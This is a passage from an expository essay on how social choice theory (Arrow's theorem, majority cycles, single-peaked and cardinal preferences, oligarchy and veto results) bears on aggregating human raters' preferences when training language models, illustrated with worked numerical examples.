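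They tested the theory on artificial data with cycles built in and on three real datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, Sushi rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench human judgments of chatbot answers in multi-turn conversations. They embedded the items with off-the-shelf language encoders and varied the number of dimensions. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

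Cycles alone can't produce that middle minimum if the larger embeddings contain the smaller ones and the scores fit as well as possible. Imperfect fitting is one possible explanation. For DPO, Dong and colleagues kept the trained policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of indistinguishable responses, so the scores may not have been the best available for each embedding.

The experiments also don't show how often cycles occur, because Dong and colleagues plot the two parts of the loss as curves and don't count how many sets of three responses form a cycle. They treat the win rates in each dataset as the population's true rates, so where only a few people judged a pair, sampling noise could contribute to the agreement cost.

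Training can also change the cycle rate by changing which responses the model produces. Dong and colleagues analyse a process that repeatedly fits a reward model and then makes high-scoring responses more common. They prove that the cycle rate can rise or fall between rounds, depending on whether the responses in cycles have high or low scores. A rate measured on one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

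### What would settle the question

A study of cycles in language-model feedback would need prompts from real use and, for each prompt, at least three responses from the model in training. Each rater should judge every pair and be allowed to report no preference. Repeating some pairs later would show how often raters contradict themselves. The researchers should count cycles before grouping similar responses, since grouping can hide cycles. They should also report separately how often a cycle prevents any response from beating all the others.

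The number of raters needed to confirm a cycle depends on how large its majorities are. If every rater has a consistent ranking, the weakest majority in a cycle of three can't exceed two thirds, because each ranking agrees with at most two of the cycle's three preferences. Distinguishing a two-thirds majority from an even split by two standard errors requires 36 raters. A 60% majority requires 100, and a 55% majority requires 400.

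The rarer cycles are, the more prompts a study needs to detect them. If researchers tested one set of three responses for each of 300 prompts and found no cycles, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. With 100 raters per prompt, this would take 90,000 comparisons, which would cost at least $90,000 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more each. The study would still miss many cycles with majorities narrower than 60%.

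## Are raters' real preferences orderly enough to avoid the theorem?

Arrow's theorem covers rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, a condition called unrestricted domain, but raters may not hold every possible set. Conitzer and colleagues describe weakening Arrow's independence condition as the general way to avoid dictators and similar concentrations of power. A developer could instead give up unrestricted domain if raters' preferences follow a pattern that rules out majority cycles. Majority voting on each pair would then meet Arrow's other four conditions. The philosopher Christian List points out that people don't have to agree to avoid the problem, as long as their disagreements have the right structure.

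### Responses on a line

The best-known pattern is single-peaked preferences, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Responses lie on a line, and each rater likes them less the further they are from that rater's favourite, on either side. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to drink wine while taking a painkiller. The model writes five responses, from least to most cautious:

- A answers in one line.
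- B adds a brief warning.
- C explains who is at risk and why.
- D gives general information and recommends asking a pharmacist.
- E refuses to answer.

Raters 1 and 2 like A best, rater 3 likes C, rater 4 likes D and rater 5 likes E. The median favourite is C. Raters 3, 4 and 5 prefer C to A and B because C is closer to what they want, and raters 1, 2 and 3 prefer C to D and E for the same reason. C therefore beats every other response, which makes it the Condorcet winner, although A has twice as many first places as C. The argument works for any odd number of raters, because the median rater and everyone on one side of them always form a majority.

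It also works for any number of responses. Liu and colleagues found that a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of responses grows, but they assumed rankings close to random.

The majority preferences also form a complete ranking. Suppose three responses formed a cycle. The one in the middle of the line, Y, would lose to one of the others, X, and X would lose to the third, Z. Any two majorities share at least one rater, so some rater would prefer Z to X and X to Y. That rater would rank Y last even though Y lies between the other two, which single-peaked preferences don't allow.

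When the number of raters is even, ties can make the majority preference intransitive. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give an example with four raters in which B ties with C and C ties with A, although everyone prefers B to A. Strict majorities still never form a cycle.

Standard training doesn't automatically benefit from orderly preferences. In the earlier five-rater example, nobody ever ranked B last, so the preferences were single-peaked throughout, with B in the middle of the line. Bradley–Terry training still changed the order of A and B when two raters changed their minds about C. Copeland's rule avoids this because it reproduces the majority ranking whenever one exists.

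### Other patterns that prevent cycles

Single-peakedness is not the only pattern that works:

- Value restriction, which Sen proposed in 1966, requires every set of three responses to include one that no rater ranks first among the three, one that no rater ranks second, or one that no rater ranks last. A cycle needs raters with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, which put every response in every position.
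- Single-crossing preferences allow the raters to stand in a line so that, for each pair of responses, everyone who prefers A stands on one side and everyone who prefers B on the other. With an odd number of raters, the middle rater is in the majority on every pair, so the majority ranking is that rater's ranking.
- Approve-or-reject preferences divide the responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the rater is indifferent within each group. Majority voting then ranks responses by their number of approvals, and numbers can't form a cycle.

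Raters' actual preferences must be approve-or-reject. Giving raters a thumbs-up button doesn't make their preferences so, because a rater may approve of two responses and still prefer one to the other.

Single-peaked preferences also avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because picking the median favourite is strategyproof. Raters can't pull the median towards their own favourite by misreporting it, as in the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues.

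In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified every rule that treats raters alike, is strategyproof and never picks a response if everyone prefers another. With n raters, each such rule adds n − 1 fixed votes to the raters' favourites and picks the median of them all. In the painkiller example, a developer would add four fixed votes. Two at each end of the line give the ordinary median, C. One at A and three at E give D, and all four at E give the most cautious favourite, E. So the developer can favour caution without giving raters a reason to lie. But the developer has to fix the line in advance, because otherwise a misreport could change it.

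Some raters might dislike half-answers most and prefer either a full answer or a clear refusal. If every rater has a least favourite point on the line and prefers responses further from it, cycles still can't occur. But Elkind and colleagues report that a strategyproof rule can then choose only one of the two ends.

### A second feature

A reward model normally uses many features of a response. Ge and colleagues assume that each rater also scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. With only one feature, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Raters with a positive weight all rank the responses in the same order, raters with a negative weight rank them in reverse, and the larger group decides every comparison.

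Two features are enough for a cycle. Let the horizontal direction stand for length and the vertical direction for warmth, both relative to an average response. Put A, B and C on a circle of radius 1, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A is long and neither warm nor cold, B is fairly short and warm, and C is fairly short and cold. The raters' weights, also of length 1, point towards 30, 150 and 270 degrees. Rater 1 likes length and some warmth, rater 2 likes brevity and some warmth, and rater 3 cares only about avoiding warmth. Each score is the cosine of the angle between the rater's direction and the response's:

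| | A (0°) | B (120°) | C (240°) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (30°) | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | A, B, C |
| Rater 2 (150°) | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | B, C, A |
| Rater 3 (270°) | 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 | C, A, B |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, as in the necklace example. Elkind and colleagues draw the same cycle for voters who prefer whichever option is nearest to their ideal point. Each of the six possible rankings takes up a sixth of the circle, so if raters' weights pointed in random directions, every ranking would be equally likely (impartial culture), and large groups would produce a cycle 8.8% of the time. Giving the reward model only one of the two features would hide the conflict without resolving it, as in the example from Dong and colleagues.

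Agreement that one feature is good does prevent cycles when there are two features. Suppose every rater values accuracy, and they differ only in how much they like or dislike length. If we order the raters by their weight on length divided by their weight on accuracy, the preferred response in any pair changes at most once along that order, so their preferences are single-crossing.

With three features, even complete agreement about what is good doesn't prevent a cycle:

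| | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A rater who cares most about accuracy ranks the responses A, B, C. One who cares most about warmth ranks them B, C, A, and one who cares most about brevity ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle would appear even if each rater valued all three qualities and gave their favourite only 10% more weight than the others, because the responses have the same total score and small differences in emphasis decide every comparison. Competing answers from a capable model may often have similarly close totals.

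### Compromise in several dimensions

When responses vary along one dimension, the median rater's ideal is a stable compromise, meaning that no majority prefers to move away from it. In 1967 Charles Plott showed that a stable compromise rarely exists with more dimensions. Suppose each rater has an ideal combination of length and warmth, and likes responses less the further they are from it. If the number of raters is odd and exactly one has their ideal at the proposed compromise, it is stable only if the others can be paired so that the two raters in each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions. A slight change in one rater's ideal is usually enough to break this pattern.

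For example, suppose three raters' ideals are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. The centre is equally far from all three, at 0.58. But the midpoint of any side is only 0.5 from two of the raters' ideals, so those two would vote for it over the centre, even though it is 0.87 from the third rater's ideal.

In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that, if there is no stable point and raters judge responses by distance from their own ideal, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Whoever chose the order of the comparisons could get any result, including one that every rater dislikes. However, McKelvey's theorem assumes that every combination of features is available, so a prompt with only a few sampled responses may still have a Condorcet winner.

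Voting on each feature separately would avoid the cycle, but it can violate the Pareto condition. Suppose three raters vote on whether a response should include a warning, an example and a source. Each rater gains 1 point from each of two additions and loses 3 points from the other. If each rater dislikes a different addition, all three additions win by two to one. Every rater ends up with −1, although leaving everything out would have given them all 0.

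*Aggregation* gives a theorem for yes-or-no features like these. If a rater's opinion of one feature never depends on the others, the only strategyproof rules that can produce every combination of features decide each feature separately. According to the textbook, helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty often don't meet this condition, because a very helpful response may carry some risk of harm.

### Arrow's theorem on restricted domains

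McKelvey's result concerns majority voting, so another rule might still meet Arrow's conditions when preferences depend on several features. Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1979 that restrictions like this often don't help. They considered people choosing among bundles of public goods, such as parks and roads, where everyone wants more of each and preferences are continuous and convex. Many rankings are impossible in this setting, but Arrow's theorem still holds. The argument has three steps:

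1. Call three options a free triple if people might rank them in any of the six orders. Arrow's theorem applies to those three alone, so one person dictates the ranking of them.
2. If two free triples share a pair of options, they have the same dictator, because two different dictators could disagree about that pair.
3. If chains of overlapping free triples connect all the pairs, one person dictates the whole ranking.

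The same argument applies to raters who score responses by a weighted sum of two features, if any weights are possible. Any three responses that don't lie on a line form a free triple, because turning a rater's weights through a full circle produces all six rankings. If no three responses lie on a line, overlapping triples connect every pair, so Arrow's theorem applies in full. The accuracy, warmth and brevity example also contains a free triple, even if no rater gives any quality a negative weight.

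Which rankings a restriction removes matters more than how many. Ge and colleagues note that the number of rankings linear weights can produce grows only polynomially with the number of responses. With two features and ten responses, linear weights can produce at most 90 of the about 3.6 million possible rankings, yet Arrow's theorem still holds. Single-peaked preferences on a fixed line allow more rankings of ten responses, 512, but majority voting never produces a cycle.

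*A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) studies restrictions on preferences through the shape that the allowed preferences form, and proves that single-peaked preferences form a shape that can shrink smoothly to a point. With three responses, the six possible rankings form a ring in which neighbouring rankings differ by one swap. If nobody may rank B last, two neighbouring rankings disappear and the ring becomes an arc, which, unlike the ring, can shrink to a point while staying within itself.

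Michel Le Breton and John Weymark's 2011 survey covers many other domains from economics. Arrow's conditions are still incompatible on many of them. The main exception is single-peaked preferences over one dimension.

### How orderly are real preferences?

Single-peaked preferences are unlikely to arise by chance. With three responses, raters' preferences are single-peaked if at least one response is nobody's last choice. In *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, Lackner and Lackner (2015) calculate how often this happens under impartial culture, where each rater's ranking is independent and every ranking is equally likely. The chance is 38% with five raters, 5% with ten and about 0.01% with 25. With five raters and five responses, the chance of single-peaked preferences is below 0.3%.

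Lackner and Lackner also study a model in which rankings cluster around one shared ranking. Each swap of neighbouring responses away from the shared ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by a factor φ. With five responses, 50 raters and φ at 0.05, preferences are single-peaked at least 49% of the time. But about 82% of raters then hold the shared ranking exactly, so majority voting would almost certainly work anyway. They cite estimates of φ from real data that range from 0.7 to almost 1. At those values, rankings vary far too much for single-peakedness to be likely.

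Real rankings also seldom fit a line exactly. *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph* (2020) tested judges' rankings from figure-skating competitions in 1998, and none of the 20 sets was single-peaked, although the judges largely agreed. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* cites a study that found most of the real elections it measured were far from single-peaked.

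Cycles can be rare even when many profiles aren't single-peaked. With five raters and three responses under impartial culture, 62% of profiles aren't single-peaked, but only 6.9% contain a cycle. When most raters are single-peaked, there is also a limit on how strong a cycle can be. Suppose a share u of raters ranks the middle one of three responses last, and everyone else is single-peaked. In any cycle, the middle response Y loses to one of the outer responses, X, and X loses to the other, Z. Only raters with the ranking Z, X, Y can belong to both majorities, and they make up at most u of all raters. The two majorities therefore add up to at most 1 + u, so one of them is at most (1 + u)/2. If 10% of raters rank the middle response last, any cycle must include a majority of 55% or less.

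### Does discussion help?

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured the largest share of people whose preferences fit a single line. They used nine Deliberative Polls. In each poll, a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing materials, then spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues, both before and after deliberating.

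The share that fitted a line rose by 10 percentage points on average. On seven issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy in Texas, it rose from 49% to about 63%. On the three most prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy, it started at 75% and hardly changed. At least two thirds of people with strict rankings of three options always fit some line, so 75% shows less order than it seems to. By the calculation above, a cycle could still occur at 75%, with every majority above 60%.

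Discussion made participants' preferences more orderly even though it reduced agreement. The chance that two randomly chosen participants shared a favourite fell by about five percentage points on average. People seem to have moved towards a shared view of what the disagreement was about. Orderliness rose by 15 points among participants who did better on factual questions afterwards and by 5 points among the rest, which suggests that learning played a part. But nine of the 13 issues concerned electricity in Texas, so the evidence is narrower than the number of issues suggests.

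Discussion may also create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. This tended to happen in the computer simulations in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

A developer could organise discussions among raters before they label responses, though this would cost much more than collecting quick comparisons. It would also change whose preferences the model learns, because most users won't have had such discussions.

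### Agreed and contested prompts

Recent tests in machine learning have studied automatic measures and AI judges, which give only indirect evidence about human raters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures of performance as voters and language models as the options. It uses results from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, and six measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three models. This shows that cycles are easy to find when voters rank the options by different criteria, as written principles often do. It doesn't show how often cycles occur, because a single cycle was enough for a subject to count.

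According to *ELSPR* (2025), a single AI judge can contradict itself for much the same reasons as a human rater, when responses are very similar or each has a different advantage. This could put cycles into training data even without disagreement between judges.

Whether human raters' preferences need structure depends on the prompt. If more than half of the raters hold the same ranking, majority voting returns that ranking, however disorderly the other rankings are. Cycles are also impossible if every majority is larger than two thirds. Many questions with a correct answer probably meet one of these conditions, and for those a developer doesn't need to find a way to arrange the responses along a line.

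Whether raters' preferences on a contested prompt are single-peaked depends on what they disagree about. If the only issue is how blunt to be about a user's poem, their preferences may well be single-peaked. A political question could divide them over accuracy, neutrality, tone and length all at once, and majority preferences could then form a cycle. Zhang and colleagues found that length, which seems to be a single dimension, was the most common cause of disagreement in two datasets. But raters in those datasets compared only two responses per prompt. Any preferences between two responses are single-peaked, so these comparisons can't show whether preferences among three or more would be.

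## Does knowing how strongly raters feel remove the impossibility?

In Arrow's framework, a rater who finds A slightly better than B counts the same as one who finds A acceptable and B intolerable. Sen proved in 1970 that collecting cardinal information, meaning data on how strongly a rater prefers one response to another, doesn't remove the impossibility unless we can also compare one rater's strength of feeling with another's.

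### Scores without a common scale

Suppose three raters score two responses out of ten:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 19 |

B leads by 19 to 13. But perhaps rater 3 uses bigger numbers, so that ten of rater 3's points mean as much as one of anyone else's. Dividing rater 3's scores by ten gives A 0.1 and B 0.9, and A now leads by 12.1 to 10.9. The scores alone don't show which totals are right.

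Without a common scale, adding a constant to all of one rater's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the information they carry, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. An aggregation rule should therefore give the same collective ranking after any such change, even if each rater's scores change differently. Independence now means that the collective order of A and B depends only on the scores that raters give A and B.

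Take any two sets of scores in which each rater orders A and B the same way.

1. Stretch and shift each rater's scores in the first set until their scores for A and B match those in the second. If a rater gave 6 and 5 in the first set and 9 and 1 in the second, multiply by 8 and subtract 39. This is always possible because the two scores are in the same order. A tie needs only a shift.
2. The collective ranking of the first set stays the same, because the information hasn't changed.
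3. The two sets now have the same scores for A and B, so independence gives A and B the same collective order in both.

The collective order of A and B therefore depends only on how each rater orders them, which is Arrow's original condition. With three or more responses and Arrow's other conditions, the rule must have a dictator.

Roberts (2006) explains the result in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. One person's scale can show that a rater prefers A to B twice as strongly as B to C. But that comparison involves three responses, and independence lets the rule use only information about the two it is ranking.

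Relaxing independence a little makes cardinal information useful. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers of shared systems such as power grids, describes a rule based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. The rule multiplies together each person's gain over a fixed benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is a refusal to answer, which all three raters score at 0. Then A gets 6 × 6 × 1 = 36 and B gets 5 × 5 × 9 = 225. Dividing rater 3's scores by ten divides both products by ten, so B still wins.

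But the order of A and B now depends on how raters score the refusal. If raters 1 and 2 scored it at 4.9, A would get 1.21 and B would get 0.09. The rule also requires every rater to like the benchmark less than every other option, and some raters may prefer a refusal to an answer on a sensitive prompt.

### Comparing one rater with another

If the developer can compare raters, several rules satisfy the score version of independence together with Arrow's other conditions:

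| What the developer can compare across raters | A rule this permits |
|---|---|
| Differences between scores | Add up the scores |
| Levels of satisfaction | Rank responses by how the worst-off rater fares |
| Which side of a fixed threshold each rater is on | Count the raters below the threshold |

These rules can still violate Arrow's original condition, because the order of A and B may change when raters feel more or less strongly about them.

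If differences are comparable, a point is worth the same to every rater, although each may have a different zero. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) proves that if the developer can compare only these differences, adding up the scores is the only rule that satisfies independence, treats raters alike and never overrides a preference that nobody opposes. According to Roberts, dropping the requirement to treat raters alike also allows weighted sums.

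With comparable levels, the developer can tell which rater is worse off but not by how much. Suppose A gives three raters 9, 9 and 3, and B gives them 5, 5 and 4. A has the higher total, but B is better for the worst-off rater. The rule in the table picks B, and would still pick it if a thousand raters preferred A as strongly as the first two do.

Being able to compare people's welfare levels doesn't by itself mean that a rule must favour the worst off. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that a rule that sides with the best-off person meets the same basic conditions as one that sides with the worst-off, so they need a further condition to exclude it.

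The threshold rule comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. It prefers the response that fewer raters score below zero, and one rater chosen in advance breaks ties. A thumbs-down button could supply the threshold if every rater used it only for responses they found unacceptable. The threshold must have a fixed meaning, because d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if raters share a zero but nobody knows where it is, and a point may be worth more to one rater than to another, the developer is no better off than with no comparisons between raters.

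Comparisons between raters don't have to be exact. Sen argues that we can be sure Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even without a precise scale. In the first example, moving from A to B lowers the scores of raters 1 and 2 by one point each and raises rater 3's by eight. B therefore has the higher total as long as a point for rater 3 is worth more than a quarter of a point for rater 1 or 2. A developer who was confident of that could choose B without knowing the exact rate.

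Some restrictions remain even when both levels and differences can be compared between people. In Roberts's two-person example, a rule that treats scores of 10 and 10 as equally good as 8 and 14 must also treat 6 and 18 as equally good. Such a rule can't increase the penalty per point of inequality as the gap widens.

### Preferences over gambles

Economists often measure strength of preference by asking about gambles. If a rater is indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C, then B is halfway between A and C on that rater's scale. Numbers with this property are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They don't provide a way to compare one rater's scale with another's, so Sen's theorem still applies.

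John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem does not contradict this, though it may seem to. It assumes that individuals and society all choose consistently among gambles, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Society's preferences must then match a weighted sum of individual utilities. Weymark (2012) points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi considers only one profile, so independence plays no part in his theorem.

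Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine what weights a developer should use, because dividing rater 3's utilities by ten and multiplying that rater's weight by ten gives the same sum. Sen and Weymark object that Harsanyi never connects these utilities to well-being. Two raters might benefit equally from every response but report different utilities because one is more cautious about gambles. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being has a precise numerical meaning of its own.

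Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's impossibility would persist if individuals and society both expressed their preferences as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved him right if the aggregation rule must also be continuous, meaning that tiny changes in people's utilities never make the result jump. Without continuity, the conjecture is false. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* shows that, with finitely many options, no continuous rule can both treat people alike and respect unanimity.

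### What a 60% win rate measures

The fitted reward gap between A and B depends on how many raters prefer each one, not on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A over B, which gives a gap of 0.41. If those 60 each prefer A by one point and the other 40 each prefer B by ten, B has the higher total by 340 points. If the 60 each prefer A by ten points and the 40 each prefer B by one, A has the higher total by 560. The win rate and the reward gap are the same in both cases.

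A single person's repeated choices reveal something about strength of preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks A 60% of the time has a weaker preference than someone who picks it 90% of the time. Pooling different people's choices mixes each person's inconsistency with disagreement between people. Halpern and colleagues explain that win rates would reliably reveal the average strength of preference only if the chance of choosing A rose linearly with A's lead, meaning how much more the rater values A than the alternative. But the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the lead grows. If A leads by 5 points, a rater picks it 99.3% of the time, and if A leads by 10 points, 99.995% of the time, so doubling a strong preference barely changes the data.

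With one comparison per rater, a developer can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Asking each rater about the same pair twice would help, because indifferent raters who choose at random would repeat their answer only half the time, while raters with strong views would nearly always repeat theirs. Halpern and colleagues report that when raters' values are linear in known features, two comparisons per rater are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the whole distribution of rater types. The developer has to record which labels came from the same person.

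They also report a theorem by Gölz and others on how much welfare can be lost because this information is missing. It assumes that each rater's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the chance of choosing A over B is σ(η × A's lead in reward), where a larger η means more consistent choices. When η is large, no method that gets one comparison per rater can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best possible average reward. Standard reward learning without the penalty for drift can guarantee at most about 1/η. At η = 20, these limits are roughly 10% and 5%.

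More consistent raters make the worst case worse because a rater who always picks the better response gives the same label whether it is slightly better or far better. An inconsistent rater sometimes reveals that the difference is small by picking the worse response.

### Graded labels, money and response times

Developers usually discard raters' grades of how much better the winner is, but keeping them could remove some cycles. In the necklace example, suppose each rater's first choice beats their second by one point and their third by two, and their second beats their third by one. Raters 1 and 3 each prefer A to B by one point and rater 2 prefers B to A by two, so A and B tie. The other two pairs tie in the same way, so the cycle disappears.

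This works only if the grades can be added and mean the same thing to every rater. If raters used "much better" for both one-point and two-point gaps, every label would count equally and the cycle would return. And if each of rater 2's points represented a weaker preference than the other raters' points, A would beat B.

There is little direct evidence on how consistently raters use such scales. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) says that annotators often don't know how to quantify the quality of an example, even on a scale with a few labelled steps, but the studies it cites are from 2011 and 2017. It also notes that two methods from 2024 that adjust training for strength of preference estimate it with a reward model fitted to plain comparisons. These estimates don't add the missing information, because the differences between the model's scores come from the same win rates.

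*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* instead asks people how much they would pay for one response over another. Money gives everyone the same unit, but a dollar matters more to some people than to others. If rater 3 in the first example had a tenth as much to spend as the others and cut every bid to a tenth, A would win instead of B, though nobody's feelings had changed. Adding up bids therefore gives wealthier raters more influence, unless the developer corrects for income.

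Response times are easier to collect because the interface can record them automatically. According to Halpern and colleagues, they can carry information about strength of preference that plain labels omit. A quick choice may indicate a clear preference, but it may also come from a fast reader, a short pair of responses or a rater who isn't paying attention. Comparing one rater's times on similar pairs avoids some of these problems, but it still produces a separate scale for each rater.

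Comparing levels of satisfaction is also difficult because, as Sen observes, people living with long deprivation may adjust their desires and take pleasure in small things, so their reported satisfaction understates how badly off they are. Similarly, users whose language a model handles poorly may come to expect bad answers and give a mediocre one a high score. A rule meant to help the worst off would then fail to identify them.

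### When averaging scores satisfies independence

Averaging scores satisfies the score version of independence if the same raters score both A and B and their scores don't depend on what else they see. Changing C then can't affect the average for A or B.

Raters may instead grade relative to the other responses in front of them. Hall and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong, which the following table adapts by using scores in place of costs. Suppose raters privately value three responses as follows, but stretch their reported scores so that the worst response gets 0 and the best gets 10:

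| | A | B | C at first | C after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Rater 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

At first, rater 1 reports 10 for A and 0 for B, and rater 2 reports the opposite, so A and B tie. After the change, rater 1 reports 6.7 for A and 0 for B, and rater 2 reports 6.7 for A and 10 for B. A now leads by 13.3 to 10, although neither rater changed their mind about A or B. A developer could accidentally cause the same shift by sampling a different third response.

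If raters see two responses at a time and stretch their scores in this way, every winner gets 10 and every loser gets 0. When every rater has compared every pair, a response's total is ten times its Borda count. The resulting ranking is the same one that plain comparisons would give, even though the interface appears to collect cardinal information.

Sparse data cause a different problem, because each rater scores only some of the responses. Suppose two raters both prefer A to B, but a strict one would score A at 6 and B at 5, while a generous one would score A at 9 and B at 8. If the strict rater scores only A and the generous one scores only B, B leads by 8 to 6. Subtracting each rater's average score would correct for generosity, but the order of A and B would then depend on which other responses each rater happened to score.

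One remedy is to have every rater score the same few anchor responses, then rescale each rater's scores so that the anchor scores match. The order of A and B would then depend on the anchors but not on any other response. This assumes that the gap between the anchors matters equally to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about equating people's most and least preferred outcomes, because someone content with cheap food would count as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar. Anchoring corrects the distortion if rater 3 merely uses bigger numbers, but if rater 3 cares more, it removes the information about strength of feeling that the developer wanted to collect.

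## Does it help that a model only has to answer, not to rank?

A model only has to give a user one response. Arrow's theorem is about rules that produce a full collective ranking, so a developer might hope to avoid it by using a rule that only picks a response.

A developer could ask, at minimum, for an unbeaten response, meaning one to which the collective prefers no other. With finitely many responses, every nonempty set of responses contains an unbeaten one exactly when the collective preferences have no cycle. If there is a cycle, each response in it loses to another in the cycle. If there is none, a developer who keeps switching to a response that beats the current one must eventually stop at an unbeaten response.

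A stronger requirement is that strict collective preferences are transitive, though ties need not be. Suppose a developer splits candidate responses into batches, picks the best in each batch, and then chooses among the winners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Plott showed in 1973 that if this requirement is met, the final choice doesn't depend on the batches. Majority voting in the necklace example doesn't meet it, since the batches {A, B} and {B, C} lead to A, but {A, C} and {B, C} lead to B.

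### Oligarchies and vetoes

Gibbard's oligarchy theorem applies to any rule for three or more responses that accepts every profile, satisfies the Pareto condition and Arrow's independence, and always produces transitive strict preferences. Under such a rule, some group of raters gets whatever its members agree on, and each member can veto any collective preference that opposes theirs. The result first appeared in a term paper that Gibbard wrote as a student for a seminar that Arrow, John Rawls and Sen taught at Harvard in 1968–69, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

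Allowing the rule to leave some pairs of responses unranked doesn't help either. *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark, 1984) shows that if full transitivity is still required, there is again a group whose unanimous preferences prevail, and the rule can't rank a pair on which two members of that group disagree.

An oligarchy might consist of three safety reviewers among 100 raters. When comparing two responses, the three overrule the other 97 if they agree, but the responses tie if they disagree, even if the other 97 all prefer the same one. A rule that treats raters alike must put everyone in the oligarchy, so if no rater is indifferent, one response beats another only by a unanimous vote. Even if each rater independently had a 90% chance of preferring A to B, all 100 would agree on only about one such pair in 38,000. In the necklace example, all three responses would tie,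 which gives the developer no guidance.

Requiring only that there are no cycles weakens these powers but doesn't remove them. Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein (1972), in *General possibility theorems for group decisions*, proved that some rater must have a veto if the rule also satisfies the Pareto condition, Arrow's independence and "positive responsiveness". A veto means that if this rater prefers A to B, the collective can't put B above A (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977, *Some new impossibility theorems*). Positive responsiveness requires that if A at least ties with B and one rater then moves towards A, A comes out ahead. The theorem needs at least three responses, because majority voting between two meets all the conditions without giving anyone a veto.

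This kind of veto lets a rater protect a response but not remove one they hate. If the rater likes a dangerous response best, no other response can beat it, so it remains among the unbeaten ones.

If the rule doesn't have to satisfy positive responsiveness, a developer can avoid individual vetoes by requiring large majorities. Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, describe a rule for q responses that puts A above B only if more than (q − 1)/q of the raters with a preference between them prefer A. This rule can't produce a cycle, because each rater's ranking contradicts at least one step of any cycle, so the steps can't all have that much support. With 100 raters, A needs 67 votes to rank above B if there are three responses and 91 if there are ten. With 100 responses it needs all 100 votes, so every rater has a veto.

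Rules that treat responses alike, and never penalise a response for gaining support, can't do much better. Holliday and Kelley cite a 1977 theorem by Blau and Deb about such rules. If the rule satisfies Arrow's independence and never cycles, then however the raters are divided into groups, with at most as many groups as responses, some group has a veto. The necklace example shows why. Only rater 2 opposes putting A above B, only rater 3 opposes B above C, and only rater 1 opposes C above A. If none of them had a veto, the rule would put A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is a cycle.

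When there are at least as many responses as raters, each group can be a single person. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) reaches a similar conclusion without requiring the rule to treat responses alike. If responses outnumber raters, some rater has a veto over at least a certain share of the pairs, and that share approaches 100% as responses are added. This is a problem for language models because they can write a practically unlimited number of responses. A developer who compares only eight responses using 100 raters can avoid individual vetoes, but the supermajority rule would require 88 votes to put one response above another.

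### Changing the standard with the context

These theorems all keep Arrow's independence, and Holliday and Kelley argue that a practical rule has to weaken it. In their model, A's advantage over B depends only on how raters order A and B, but how large an advantage A needs may depend on the other responses. A two-to-one majority for A over B seems sufficient if everyone ranks C last. In the necklace cycle the same majority can't be enough, because each of the three responses has that majority over another. One rule that fits their model, Split Cycle, disregards the narrowest majority in each cycle. The majorities in the necklace cycle are all the same size, so Split Cycle disregards all three and the responses tie.

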